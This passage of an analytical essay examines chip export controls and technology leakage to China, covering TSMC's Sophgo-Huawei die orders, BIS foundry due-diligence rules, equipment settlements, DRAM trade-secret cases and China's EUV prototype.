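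Huawei's design seems to have reached TSMC through an ordinary order of this kind. TechSpot, relaying Reuters' unnamed sources, reports that Huawei gave the design to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer not then on the Entity List, and that Sophgo gave it to TSMC. In a letter to BIS, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China (2026), calls Sophgo a Huawei front company, a claim no court has tested.

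Hiding Huawei's name would not have removed the need for a licence, because from late 2023 a processor as powerful as the 910B needed one to go to any company in China, including Sophgo. TSMC presumably either believed the chip fell below the performance threshold or did not check.

TSMC could not easily have checked who its chips were for. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* points out that a foundry cannot tell from a design who drew it or who will use the chip. BIS largely conceded this in its later rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The agency noted that a contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and that a chip's performance is hard to work out even with the file. If another company packages the chip, the foundry may also not know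 what the finished product will contain. In 2023 BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance threshold, and that a customer could design a chip with just under 50 billion.

Still, TSMC knew the manufacturing process, the size of the die and how many Sophgo wanted. The die had tens of billions of transistors and must have been very expensive to develop, yet it came from a little-known company affiliated with a designer of bitcoin-mining hardware. Tom's Hardware wrote that this should probably have raised the alarm, which seems fair. TSMC had also made the 910B's predecessor, so it may have had a similar layout in its archive, though its contract with Huawei may have barred it from comparing the two. The machinists at SCOPE in Malaysia,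 who cut parts for Libya's centrifuges, had much less information to judge their order by.

The teardown let analysts identify the foundry without relying on paperwork. In a teardown, analysts strip off the package, photograph the bare silicon and cut through it to measure the transistors under an electron microscope. Foundries use different dimensions and materials, so an expert can tell a TSMC die from one made by SMIC, China's largest foundry, even when both companies give their process the same name. The teardown could not identify the customer, but investigators also had the design that Sophgo had ordered, which matched the one in the 910B, according to the people quoted in BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*.

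Sophgo began receiving dies from TSMC in 2023. Evertiq reports that TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending AI chips of the 7-nanometre generation or newer to China.

### Several years of Ascend processors

The estimates of how many dies TSMC made are in the millions. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei* relays a figure of nearly 3 million from Reuters. Moolenaar's letter puts the value of the wafers at roughly $500 million, a number he takes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The two figures are compatible:

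- At very roughly $10,000 for a 7-nanometre wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers.
- About 80 dies of this size fit on a wafer, which makes 4 million.
- If three-quarters of them worked, TSMC delivered 3 million.

This is only a check that the estimates agree, since the wafer price and the share of working dies are themselves guesses.

The 910B uses one of these dies and its successor, the 910C, uses two. Three million dies would be enough for 3 million 910Bs or 1.5 million 910Cs, minus losses in packaging. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that he expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 Ascend processors that year. At that rate, 1.5 million 910Cs would take more than seven years to make. Other estimates of Huawei's production were higher, but even at three times Kessler's figure, 1.5 million processors would take more than two years.

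Huawei was still using the dies long after the shipments stopped. According to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), TechInsights said in October 2025 that it had found them in several samples of the 910C. The samples also contained an older type of high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. BIS restricted exports of such memory in December 2024, so Huawei may run out of it before the dies.

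If all the dies in the Sophgo order went into 910Cs, it supplied about ten times as many processors as were smuggled into China in 2024, which Grunewald and Fist put at 140,000 AI chips in their median estimate. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the order's importance, because the best smuggled Nvidia chips were more powerful and came with better software. But one foundry customer may still have supplied Chinese companies with more computing power than a year of smuggling.

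TSMC's spokesperson said that it had always complied with the rules and had shipped nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020, Taiwan News reported. The claim about shipments can be true if TSMC thought it was supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any involvement and said it had given TSMC evidence that it "has nothing to do with the Huawei investigation", according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. The denial is hard to reconcile with the matching designs, although the report of the match relies on unnamed sources. Huawei said it had never brought the 910B to market, which is odd because TechInsights had obtained one and taken it apart.

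### The case against TSMC

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the American investigation. The $1 billion looks like the legal maximum rather than a forecast, because the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, which was $500 million.

Companies that sold to Huawei have usually paid much less relative to the value of their sales. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate settled for $300 million over shipments worth more than $1.1 billion, about 27 percent of their value. At the same rate, TSMC would pay about $136 million. In June 2026 Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for supplying Huawei with sensors and software over four years without a licence (Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026)).

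BIS usually begins such a case with a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and a penalty and gives the company 30 days to respond. BIS had taken no formal action when Reuters published its report. In August 2026, 16 months later, Moolenaar still described the $1 billion as a potential penalty. The case may be slow because it is hard to prove what TSMC had reason to know. Washington is also reluctant to damage the company that makes nearly all of America's best AI chips.

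### Making the foundry presume the worst

BIS changed the rules much faster than it dealt with the case. In January 2025 it blacklisted Sophgo (Verdict) and issued the foundry due-diligence rule. Until then a foundry could rely to a large extent on what the customer said about a chip's performance. Now it has to presume that any logic chip it makes on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a newer one, is a restricted AI chip that needs a licence. As first written, the rule gave the foundry three ways to overcome this presumption, which the law firm ArentFox Schiff sets out:

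- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer belongs to an "authorised" group of companies from Taiwan and other friendly countries that agree to give information about themselves.
- The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and attests to its capabilities.
- A packaging company on a BIS list does the work and attests to the number of transistors.

The rule relies on facts that somebody in the supply chain can check. A foundry knows which process it is using, and a packager knows what went into the finished product. BIS's first lists had 33 approved designers and 24 packaging companies. The designers included Nvidia, Apple, Boeing and Block, a payments company that designs bitcoin-mining chips.

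Foundries must also send BIS a quarterly report on their authorised designers and complete a vetting form for each. The form includes questions about whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much, for example. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for authorised designers to apply for approved status from April to 31 December 2026, partly because the agency needed more time to process applications.

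For 18 months it was unclear whether the due-diligence rule still applied, because it depended on a worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had decided in May 2025 not to enforce. Moolenaar warned that a foundry could conclude that the due-diligence rule no longer applied either, although as far as his committee knew, TSMC and the other foundries were still following it. Two senators, one from each party, wanted BIS to go further and stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies (Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026)).

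BIS settled the question in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the same rule that restricted the rental of chips abroad. It formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule but keeps the presumption, with fewer ways to overcome it when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the location of the designer's ultimate parent company can also count, so a Chinese firm gains less by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

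The stricter rule disrupts trade that has nothing to do with AI, because companies also use the 16-nanometre process, which is more than a decade old, to make many chips for phones, televisions and cars. Within days, TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers, who now have to prove that their chips are harmless (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). Lee (2026), in the trade newspaper ETNews, reported fears in South Korea that Samsung's foundry and local packaging companies would lose business because BIS had sharply cut back the route through approved packagers. Some of this disruption may pass as companies assemble their evidence, but BIS could have avoided it only by going back to trusting customers' descriptions of their own chips.

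### What a factory tool is worth

Once Huawei uses up the TSMC dies, it will depend on SMIC, which BIS put on the Entity List in December 2020. SMIC depends on American, Dutch and Japanese machines.

Fab tools matter more than chips because they keep producing chips. An immersion scanner, which prints patterns with deep ultraviolet light, is the most advanced lithography machine that ASML has sold to China. Engineers there have reportedly built only a prototype of an EUV machine. A recent immersion scanner can expose at least 200 wafers an hour, or about 1.4 million a year if it runs 80 percent of the time. If each wafer of 7-nanometre chips needs 40 exposures and yields 40 working dies, fewer than at TSMC, one scanner could handle 35,000 wafers and 1.4 million dies a year. That is nearly half of the Sophgo order, and the scanner might keep up that rate for decades. The scanner is useless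 without hundreds of other machines, and these are round numbers, but they show why officials worry about a single shipment of equipment.

Chipmaking machines are much harder to smuggle than servers. A lithography scanner weighs tens of tonnes and arrives in many crates. The manufacturer's engineers usually install it, which can take months, and adjust it until it prints accurately. After that it needs spare parts, software updates and regular service visits. A smuggler who removed the serial number and sent the scanner through a warehouse in unmarked boxes would still make the manufacturer suspicious, because the customer would never ask for this support.

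Governments can therefore still put pressure on a fab after letting it have the equipment. In October 2022 BIS barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence, and within days American toolmakers withdrew their staff from YMTC, a large Chinese maker of memory chips. YMTC survived. A fab can train its own technicians, hire the toolmakers' former staff, and buy parts from dealers or strip them from other machines. Losing service probably reduces a fab's output and slows its progress to newer chips, but it does not shut the fab down.

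### Settlements over equipment and design software

In the largest equipment case, Applied Materials, the biggest American toolmaker, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over exports of ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. After BIS blacklisted SMIC, Applied sent equipment to its own South Korean subsidiary for assembly, and the subsidiary shipped the finished machines to SMIC in 2021 and 2022 without an American licence. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the machines' value of about $126 million.

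Everybody involved knew who the customer was and where the machines were. The case depended on whether work done in South Korea removed the machines from American jurisdiction, and BIS held that it did not. Fab tools are hard to steal because of their size, but that doesn't stop a manufacturer from selling one openly in the belief, or hope, that it needs no licence.

In a much smaller case, a European company paid BIS $1.5 million in January 2026 because its Chinese subsidiary had passed chipmaking items to a blacklisted foundry in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. American rules still applied to the items once they were in China, so handing them to a different Chinese plant required a licence. Customs officers could not have stopped the transfer, because it crossed no border.

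Design software can help a blacklisted organisation too. Cadence Design Systems, one of the few companies that make software for laying out advanced chips, pleaded guilty in July 2025 to unlawful exports to China's National University of Defense Technology. BIS had blacklisted the university in 2015 because it believed the university's supercomputers supported work on nuclear explosives. Cadence's sales went to Central South CAD Center, which was the university under another name, and some Cadence employees in China knew this. Morrison Foerster gives the administrative penalty as $95 million and the forfeitures as $45 million, which is roughly what Cadence earned from the sales.

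Applied and Cadence paid a lot relative to the value of what they sold, but they could afford it, and by then the buyer in each case had been using the goods for years.

### Sales that broke no rule

Most of the foreign equipment in Chinese fabs arrived legally. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China, found that Chinese companies bought about $38 billion worth of equipment in 2024 from the five leading toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. That was 66 percent more than in 2022 and nearly two-fifths of the five companies' sales. The total includes a great deal of equipment for older kinds of chip, which the controls were never meant to stop, and Chinese companies had good reason to stock up before the rules tightened again. The figure therefore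 shows how little the controls had reduced the trade as a whole, but it doesn't measure evasion.

The committee blamed much of this on differences between national rules. A blacklisted fab needs a licence for almost anything American, whereas the Dutch and Japanese governments mainly require licences for listed types of machine. A Japanese company could therefore sell a blacklisted fab a tool that its American competitor could not, as long as the tool was not on Japan's list. In December 2024 BIS extended its authority over foreign-made equipment, but it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because it expected them to impose their own controls.

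The toolmakers reply that these sales were legal and that a ban by one country sends the order to a foreign competitor, along with money that would have paid for research. When the report came out, the head of Tokyo Electron's U.S. business said that sales to China had already begun to fall, partly because of new rules, and that he would welcome better coordination between Washington and Tokyo. The argument about competitors is a good one against the United States acting alone but a weak one against joint controls, because many of the machines that are hardest to make have no good supplier outside the three countries.

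An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would require American officials to press allied governments for China-wide controls on the most important equipment. Under such controls, an exporter would no longer have to work out which Chinese factory would end up with a machine. The amendment also calls for a presumption of denial on sales of any controlled item to key Chinese fabs.

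Second-hand tools are harder to track than new ones. Chipmakers sell old equipment to dealers when they modernise, and a machine from a closed production line can still be useful to a fab two generations behind. The original manufacturer may not be involved in the sale, although the buyer will probably need spare parts from it later. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Samsung and SK Hynix were storing their old machines because they feared that selling them would break American rules. This keeps the equipment out of China but leaves working machines unused.

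Chinese companies also buy parts to build tools themselves. An etching machine contains pumps, valves, power supplies and ceramic pieces, many of which only a few foreign suppliers make well enough. If a government bans the finished machine but allows the parts, it gives Chinese toolmakers a protected market and the means to supply it. The committee therefore recommended controls on components as well. Enforcing them would be difficult because vacuum pumps are also used in drug factories, and a pump supplier has far more customers than ASML does. Controls would work best for the parts with the fewest other uses, such as the optics and light sources in lithography machines.

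The Entity List also allows some sales to unlisted affiliates of a listed company, because it applies to companies by name. For most of its history, a separately incorporated subsidiary could buy what its parent could not. SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that an enclosed bridge carried wafers between two SMIC fabs in Shanghai, only one of which was on the list. If so, a supplier could lawfully deliver a machine to the unlisted fab, and SMIC could use it to process wafers from the listed one.

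BIS tried to deal with this in September 2025 with its affiliates rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together own at least 50 percent. The rule took effect on 29 September, but BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November as part of a trade truce in which China relaxed its controls on exports of rare earths, gallium and other materials (Squire Patton Boggs). The rule was due to return on 10 November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension (BIS 2025). The truce gave BIS a reason to do so, since China could bring back its own controls if the rule returned.

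An ownership test would also miss some of the companies that matter most. Investment funds of the Shenzhen city government largely own several of the chip firms that American officials believe work for Huawei, and Huawei does not hold a majority stake in them. BIS had to list these firms by name, and it listed a group of them in December 2024, after they had already had time to buy equipment.

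## Chipmaking know-how carried by engineers

A Chinese fab that has bought its machines still has to combine several hundred separate operations to make working chips. Toolmakers teach customers to run each machine, but chipmakers keep their methods for combining the operations secret. Foreign companies have lost parts of this knowledge mostly through their own engineers.

### Recipes and yield

A fab builds a chip in layers. For each layer, it deposits a film, prints a pattern, etches away the unwanted material, sometimes fires ions into the silicon, then cleans and measures the wafer. Making a modern memory chip takes about 600 steps, which are listed in a document Korean engineers call a process recipe plan, or PRP. According to *China’s CXMT Stole Samsung’s Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026), the PRP gives the order of the steps and the equipment and conditions for each.

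Engineers judge a recipe by its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Small errors add up over hundreds of steps. If each of 600 steps leaves 99.9 percent of the chips undamaged, 55 percent survive them all. At 99 percent a step, about one chip in 400 survives.

Large chips suffer more than small ones, because a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. A common approximation is Y = e^(−AD), where Y is the yield, A the area of the die in square centimetres and D the number of fatal defects per square centimetre:

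| Defects per cm² | Memory die of 0.5 cm² | AI die of 7 cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 3% |

Designers reduce the effect of manufacturing defects by adding spare memory rows and switching off faulty parts of a processor. Still, a fab with mediocre know-how can sell memory chips while throwing away most of its AI dies.

A stolen recipe helps less than one might expect. Two etching machines of the same model behave slightly differently, and each drifts as its chamber gets dirty, so engineers have to keep adjusting the settings. A change at one step also affects later ones. The recipe records what worked in the original fab but not the failed attempts, and an engineer can't use it to find out why yield dropped last week. Intel had this trouble even between its own fabs. It had every document and could send its own staff, yet new fabs took so long to match the yield of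 the old ones that it adopted a policy called "Copy Exactly!", under which a new fab reproduces the original down to details that nobody can show to matter.

### An argument from bomb design

The classic argument about this kind of tacit knowledge concerns nuclear weapons. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories. The designers said that computer codes and written records could not settle whether a new design would work. That took judgment, which people developed over years of working beside experienced designers and seeing their own designs tested. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a generation of designers retired without training successors, the skill would disappear, and a later government would have to reinvent the bomb rather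 than rebuild it from records.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also cited two historical cases. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but both took longer than the Manhattan Project to build a bomb. This is weaker evidence than the interviews, because both countries spent much of that time producing plutonium, which has little to do with designing a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accepted that reinvention would be easier than invention, because computers are far better and everyone now knows that a bomb is possible.

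Chips allow a somewhat better test, because several companies have obtained a competitor's documents and yield measures how well they used them. If the argument also applies to chips, documents should help a beginner little until it hires people who have worked with them, and should help a company that already has most of the skills much more.

### TSMC's 2-nanometre files

The recipient in the Taiwanese case, Chen Li-ming, already had the skills, because he had been a yield engineer at TSMC before he took a marketing job at the Taiwanese subsidiary of the toolmaker Tokyo Electron. According to 凤凰网's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026), a Chinese news report, he began meeting former colleagues in restaurants and private homes in mid-2023 and had them log in to TSMC's database remotely so that he could get photographs of the screen. He obtained more than ten confidential documents this way, and another engineer,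 Chen Wei-chieh, also gave him files. The secrets concerned TSMC's most advanced process, at 2 nanometres, and a much older one, at 14 nanometres.

TSMC noticed irregularities and went to the authorities on 8 July 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Prosecutors indicted Chen Li-ming the next month and asked for a 14-year sentence. In April 2026 the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced him to ten years and four other people to up to six. It also fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary 150 million Taiwan dollars, about $5 million. The subsidiary was the first company Taiwan had indicted under its National Security Act over such technology. It decided not to appeal (Lee (2026), in *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*). On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected appeals by Chen Li-ming and a co-defendant also named Chen, making their sentences of ten and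 six years final (Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*).

The court found that Chen mainly wanted to improve his own performance at work, and also to help Tokyo Electron win orders from TSMC, according to WOKV's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*, an Associated Press report. The arrests had raised suspicions about China, and Fortune (2025) noted that entities with Chinese ties had often targeted Taiwanese chip companies. Tokyo Electron stresses that neither the court nor the company's own inquiry found that it had organised the theft.

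A few photographs could be enough for a toolmaker. If its engineers know what TSMC needs from an etching step, they can tune their machine to do well in TSMC's trials without knowing how to make the rest of the chip. Nobody has shown that the files went any further, but the judges punished Chen partly for the risk that they might. They gave him the heaviest sentence because he had committed five separate offences (TVBS).

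### Samsung's recipe at CXMT

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), founded in Hefei in 2016, had much more to learn. It makes DRAM, the working memory of computers. The high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need is made from stacks of DRAM, so CXMT's progress matters for Chinese AI processors as well as phones. In December 2025, South Korean prosecutors indicted ten people over the leak of Samsung's DRAM technology to the company (Reuters, *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT*, 2025).

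Prosecutors say CXMT obtained the recipe for Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM in September 2016. A Samsung researcher who was about to change jobs had copied the key information by hand into a 12-page notebook. The recipe has about 600 steps, or 50 per page, so he can't have written much more than a line for each.

CXMT allegedly had a plan for all this, called Project Hefei. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap* relays the dates from a Korean report on the prosecution's documents:

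- September 2016: obtain Samsung's recipe
- October 2016: hire key Samsung engineers
- July 2017: finish development
- August 2018: start production at 10,000 wafers a month

CXMT did not announce its first DRAM chips until 2019. Prosecutors say that it began mass-producing the generation based on Samsung's recipe in 2023, after adjusting and testing the stolen data (IBTimes UK's *Samsung Execs Charged in Massive 10nm DRAM Trillion-Won Leak to China*). Even by their account, it took about seven years to get from the notebook to mass production. That fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, though a new company also has to build a fab and find customers.

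The fullest evidence about how CXMT used the recipe comes from the trial of a former Samsung employee surnamed Jeon (이, 2026, *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*, ZDNet Korea). Jeon had spent 28 years at Samsung and was one of the first two people from there to join CXMT. Prosecutors told the appeals court that CXMT's own recipe grew from 536 steps to 615 after the company hired a specialist in ion implantation. They took this as a sign that the specialist had brought more of Samsung's technology. Jeon said he had only suspected this, but admitted that a colleague had told people to take special care to keep the new version secret.

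An experienced engineer could have looked at the recipe and seen what was missing, so the 79 extra steps don't prove that the specialist brought documents. The court has to decide whether the steps came from stolen secrets or from the specialist's own skill, and the change in the recipe would look much the same either way.

At his first trial, Jeon said that former Samsung engineers could reconstruct a recipe from memory. On appeal, he said he thought this was impossible. The first answer suited his defence, because engineers who could remember the recipe would not have needed to steal it. He gave the second while asking for a shorter sentence, but it is still more believable. Process engineers usually specialise in one kind of step, and very few would know the settings for all 600 steps.

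CXMT's Korean staff evidently knew they were taking a risk. Jeon confirmed that the company's security guidance was to assume that Samsung and South Korea's intelligence service were always nearby. Anyone who was arrested or barred from leaving the country was to send four heart symbols over WeChat.

Jeon was sentenced to seven years in April 2026. On 22 October the Seoul High Court reduced the sentence to five years because he had collected information on equipment purchases but had not worked directly on development, and because he had testified in other cases about CXMT. Another former Samsung manager, surnamed Kim, received six years and four months at a retrial in April, plus a fine of 200 million won (Asia Today's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*). His earlier sentence was six years, but the Supreme Court ordered a retrial because the lower courts had treated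 several disclosures as a single crime.

*100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026) reports that in September a former Samsung department head who was appealing his own sentence testified that the process CXMT used was Samsung's. He had a reason to show remorse, and his testimony leaves out CXMT's lawful sources. *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, traces the company's basic cell design to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed Qimonda's patents from their new owner and has said that it obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. It also hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its predecessors. Wang and colleagues think he supplied knowledge that the documents could not, such as which design choices to keep and how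 to take a cell that worked in the laboratory into volume production.

Both accounts are probably right, and there is no good way to tell how much CXMT owes to each source. Son and colleagues quote figures showing that its share of the DRAM market rose from 1 percent in 2022 to 7.6 percent in early 2026. But it made its first annual profit only in 2025, after losses of about 36.65 billion yuan ($5 billion), and Wang and colleagues attribute most of its recent profits to a worldwide memory shortage. Ten years after the notebook, CXMT had a working process, but they estimate that a given amount of its newest standard memory still costs it over 30 percent more to make than it costs Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron.

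### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned company founded in the same year as CXMT, tried to get into DRAM by paying UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, to develop a process for it. UMC hired people from Micron, the American memory maker, and one of them downloaded about 900 confidential files shortly before leaving Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary.

BIS put Jinhua on the Entity List in October 2018, and American prosecutors charged Jinhua and UMC days later. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Micron settled its own lawsuits confidentially, with UMC in 2021 and with Jinhua in December 2023. In February 2024, after a non-jury trial, a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted Jinhua because prosecutors had not proved their case. The technology was for Jinhua, but a customer may not know where its contractor's work comes from, and prosecutors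 had to prove that Jinhua did.

The acquittal came too late to help Jinhua. American toolmakers had withdrawn from its fab within days of the listing and UMC had stopped its development work, leaving the company with a building, some machines and no finished process. CXMT, which could buy most foreign equipment freely until October 2022, is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. The comparison suggests that losing access to equipment hurt Jinhua more than any court case over the documents could have, though it covers only two companies, and CXMT also had better engineers and more patient investors.

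### Thefts from ASML

ASML's best-known case concerned software that adjusts a chip's pattern so that it prints correctly. Such software can help a fab get more out of its existing scanners. Former employees in California took the code to a start-up, and in 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment, but it had little effect. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) cites court documents showing that the engineer ASML had accused filed for bankruptcy and continued to operate in Beijing with support from the Chinese government.

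In February 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken technical data from an internal system. The company said the loss was not material to its business, but it has published little about who received the data, so outsiders can't judge how it could be used. In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced a Russian engineer to three years for passing files from ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP to a contact in Russia. Russia has no chip industry that could copy a modern scanner, so the files would have been more useful for running an older production line.

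### Liang Mong-song and lawful hiring

Liang Mong-song probably moved more chipmaking skill between companies than anyone convicted in these cases, but no court has found him guilty of a crime. He worked on process development at TSMC from 1992 and left in February 2009. He then taught, first in Taiwan and later at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung. He joined Samsung in July 2011, after his two-year non-compete agreement with TSMC expired.

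TSMC sued him. In 2014 Taiwan's Intellectual Property Court ordered him not to disclose TSMC's secrets and barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, and the Supreme Court upheld the order. The ban was unusual because his non-compete agreement had already expired. The judges in effect held that someone in his position could hardly do the job without using what he knew. By the time the ban ended, Samsung was making 14-nanometre chips and had beaten TSMC to market with that generation.

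Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC in October 2017. SMIC started volume production at 14 nanometres in 2019 and was making 7-nanometre chips by 2022, without EUV machines. Liang, who ended up staying, wrote in a resignation letter in December 2020 that his team had done in about three years what takes most companies ten or more. He was arguing with his board at the time and had reason to boast. SMIC also had thousands of other engineers and a lot of foreign equipment. But it had stayed well behind its competitors before he came, and luck probably doesn't explain his record at two companies.

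The law is clearest about things an engineer carries out of the building. Taking photographs, a notebook or 900 files is theft, and judges don't need to work out how much the material helped. An engineer's general skill belongs to the engineer. The difficult cases fall in between, such as when an engineer remembers a particular setting or knows that a competitor's new approach will fail. A non-compete agreement makes the engineer wait until such knowledge is out of date, but a year or two is a short wait when the knowledge concerns a 7-nanometre process that SMIC still uses.

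In November 2025 TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice-president who had gone to Intel, citing a non-compete agreement and what it called a high likelihood that he had leaked secrets (Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025)). That claim does not establish that he leaked anything. Because Intel is an American company, the dispute is more about competition than export controls.

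Son and colleagues want South Korean courts to be able to forbid the use of leaked technology before anyone has been indicted, and even to halt production. This addresses a real weakness, since Jeon's first verdict came almost ten years after the alleged theft. But a Korean court has little power over a fab in Hefei. American rules go further in one respect. In October 2022 the US banned Americans from supporting advanced Chinese fabs, whether or not anybody has stolen anything. The ban doesn't cover Taiwanese, Korean or Dutch engineers.

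### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

China's attempt to build its own EUV lithography machine has used lawful hiring, second-hand parts and probably some evasion of export controls. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. Its report relies mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, and the Chinese government and Huawei did not comment.

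An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Each droplet becomes a plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius and gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine has to use mirrors in a vacuum to direct it onto the mask and then onto the wafer. The German company Zeiss takes months to make the mirrors.

Former ASML engineers built the prototype, and according to Reuters' sources the project would have been nearly impossible without them. They were mostly Chinese-born and recently retired, which left them with fewer professional ties to ASML. From 2019 China offered chip specialists abroad signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan, about $420,000 to $700,000. One recruit's bonus came with an identity card in a false name. Inside the compound he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Lin Nan, once ASML's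 head of light source technology, was among the specialists who moved to China. His team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

The project salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the buyer. Banks regularly auction used chipmaking equipment, and older ASML machines were on sale at Chinese auctions as late as October 2025. The prototype reportedly also contains export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports.

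About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them. A camera films each desk, and those who reassemble a part successfully get a bonus. This looks like a deliberate effort to produce tacit knowledge, since people who have rebuilt a component many times learn things that a drawing doesn't show. Huawei coordinates a wider group of companies and institutes with thousands of engineers, and keeps its own teams separate so that few people know the whole project.

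The prototype could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. It fills nearly an entire factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a bus. Its main weakness was the optics, because the project could not get mirrors like those from Zeiss. A research institute in Changchun brought the light into the optical system, but the optics still needed a lot of work.

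The Chinese government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, and the technology took nearly two more decades to produce commercial chips. China should be faster because it knows the method works and has hired people who made it work. Even after producing a working chip, though, it would still be far from a profitable yield.

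By August 2026 the prototype had still produced no chips, and China was building about five of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines a year, against ASML's 130 (James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). That output is still a real advance, because Chinese production of immersion scanners had begun only that summer (Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). But the Financial Times found that the leading Chinese model contains lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*. If so, China can't yet make even the older machine entirely from its own parts.

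In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a 15-watt EUV light source and said that 90 percent of its components were Chinese. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that mass production is three to five years away. ASML's production machines use sources of 250 watts or more, and a scanner with a 15-watt source would take up to 17 times as long over each exposure as one with a 250-watt source. Reuters did not give the power of the Shenzhen machine's light source, which may be higher than 15 watts.

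Korean specialists quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the controls are pointless. That may well explain the start-up's announcement, but not the Shenzhen project, which gave its staff false names to keep the machine secret. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, acknowledged the same month that China still depends on DUV machines (*Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture*, 2026).

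### From Almelo to Kahuta, and from Veldhoven to Shenzhen

The Shenzhen project is the chip industry's closest parallel to Khan's move from the Urenco plant at Almelo to his own at Kahuta. In both cases, a government built a secret programme around people who had learned the technology at the leading European company. The programme's buyers then went to that company's suppliers, sometimes through firms that hid who the customer was.

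The engineers are a weaker parallel. Khan was a metallurgist who had spent three and a half years at a contractor, and he took classified drawings. The public account of Shenzhen does not show that the recruits took documents, and they had experience with the machines. Some may have broken confidentiality agreements, but Reuters could not find out whether anyone had taken legal action against them. China therefore started with much more tacit knowledge than Pakistan did, and there is less evidence of theft in its case.

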